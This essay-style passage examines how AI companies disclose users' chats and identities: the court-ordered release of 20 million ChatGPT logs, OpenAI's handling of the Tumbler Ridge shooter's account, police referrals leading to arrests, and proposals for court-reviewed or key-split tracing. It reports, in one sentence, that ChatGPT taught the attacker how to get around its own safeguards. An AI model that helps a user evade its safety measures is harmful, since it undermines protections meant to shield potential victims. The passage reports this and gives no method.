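A lawsuit can expose people whom nobody suspects of anything. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later objected to producing the full sample, telling the court that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the claims (OpenAI, 2025). That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant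 chats.

OpenAI proposed to search for the relevant chats itself, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In December 2025 she refused to reconsider. She found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to privacy, given that it would remove identifying details and a protective order restricted use of the chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

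Removing names leaves other clues in the text, and such clues have been enough to identify some people in other collections. If only one chat in 10,000 identified its author, the sample would expose 2,000 people. The protective order binds the lawyers and experts who handle the chats, but it would not restrain a thief who copied them.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account. Reviewers looked at it and banned the user but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

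O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not reported the account because its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the person had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would report the first account if it found it today. In April Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

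British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). That month a journalist revealed that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, and the federal government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). In October OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

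Under OpenAI's current policy, described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review what the automated systems flag. The company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, weapon or time.

Looser criteria would probably have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but they also catch more people who would never have hurt anyone. In the example of 100 million users, suppose that strict reviewers report half of the 950 flagged misusers and 0.05% of the flagged innocent people. They report 475 misusers and 50 innocent people. If looser criteria raise those shares to 90% and 1%, they report 855 misusers and 1,000 innocent people, which is 380 more misusers and 950 more innocent people. Real figures could be much better or worse, and OpenAI has not published the data needed to calculate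 them.

### Reports that led to arrests

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including its error rates.

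The known cases vary in how much evidence existed besides the chats. In Florida, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. According to ITHome's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), she had kept many threatening texts from him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

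The texts were independent evidence, which a second flagged chat would not have been, because a novelist might produce 50 alarming chats but would not also send threats to a real person.

Police in Brazil arrested a farmer, accusing him of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's report reached them through the FBI and the Brazilian justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. That is a serious gap, because without ChatGPT's replies a reader may be unable to tell a plan from a story the user was writing with ChatGPT. The detective in Florida also received only the user's messages.

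Anthropic has also made such reports. In October 2026 deputies in Florida arrested a woman at her home after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) notes that the US Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily disclose a user's data in an emergency but sets no standard for detecting or judging one. California has a clearer rule for therapists. Its highest court held in 1976 that they must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. But an AI company may have only a few messages to judge from, whereas a therapist knows the patient.

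### Delay can cost lives

The strongest argument for fast tracing is that some people threaten to act by a certain time. The Florida man had said he would act within the month, and detectives received his chats about six days before they arrested him. A three-week tracing procedure could have finished too late. Splitting the opening key adds to the delay, because the key-holders may not all be available.

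Exposing an innocent person is also a less serious mistake than failing to prevent a murder, because it can usually be put right. Someone who loses anonymity this way may have to explain a short story to a police officer, which is unpleasant. On this view, exposing a thousand people to prevent a few killings is justified, much as airports search millions of passengers to stop a handful. By the same reasoning, a provider whose design kept it from naming a user after such a chat would have put that design ahead of the victim's life.

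Tumbler Ridge supports this argument less than it first seems to. OpenAI had the account eight months before the shooting and could have called the police the same day. It didn't because it judged that the case did not meet its criteria for doing so, and a faster way to learn the user's name would not have changed that.

### Tracing powers tend to grow

The opposing argument is that once a tracing power exists, extending it takes only a new rule. OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting violence within months, and government requests for the content of its users' chats nearly doubled from one half-year to the next. The copyright plaintiffs are using records that were not collected for copyright cases. Each step had a defensible reason, so none was an obvious one to refuse.

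Cryptography makes this worse if every request carries an encrypted identity. A provider that cannot identify a user can truthfully tell a court that it cannot comply. Once someone can decrypt the identities, a later government can order them to do so for anything it has made a crime, including a protest or an abortion, and for old requests if the provider kept them. People may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expect to be reported, and then nobody is warned.

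This argument is a good reason to decide who can open signatures, and for what purposes, before building the system, because limits are much harder to add later. It doesn't prove that tracing is always wrong. The 146 requests for content that OpenAI received in half a year amount to very few per million users.

### The provider, a court or several parties

A provider that can open signatures by itself can act fastest and knows the most about the conversation, but it would also be judging its own flags. Since British Columbia's lawsuit, a provider also has a clear reason to report too much, because missing a killer may cost it a great deal, while a wrongly reported user suffers most of the harm from that mistake. Before Tumbler Ridge, providers may have had more reason to report too little, to keep users' trust. Neither fear of lawsuits nor a wish to keep users' trust is a good basis for deciding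 whom to expose.

A court is independent and has to apply a legal standard. It can also tell the person afterwards that they were traced, and hear a complaint. But no court could examine 100,000 flags a month. A judge who hears that a monitor "catches 95% of misusers" may also wrongly conclude that the suspect is 95% likely to be guilty. And judges do not always put privacy first, as the copyright case involving OpenAI showed.

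Splitting the key among several parties prevents any one of them from tracing people in secret, but does much less to prevent honest mistakes. Three reviewers who read the same alarming chapter of a novel may all make the same error, for the same reason that three flags do. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the whole conversation with the model's replies, or a police record of threats. Apple's rule about different governments could also help. If the key-holders were in two countries, neither government could force an opening alone, but an urgent case would depend on both being willing to answer.

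The best arrangement is probably to require a court order in ordinary cases and allow an emergency route for threats to life. In an emergency, on-call key-holders could open a single signature within hours, after outside reviewers who did not know the user's name agreed that the danger was imminent. A judge would review the decision within a few days, and the user would receive notice once that was safe. Repeated flags for less urgent misuse would lead only to a block, unless investigators found evidence from another source.

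Such a group would need to publish how many flags it received, how many signatures it opened, and how many of the people it named had done nothing wrong. Without the last number, nobody could tell whether the group was preventing killings or mostly exposing innocent people, such as novelists.
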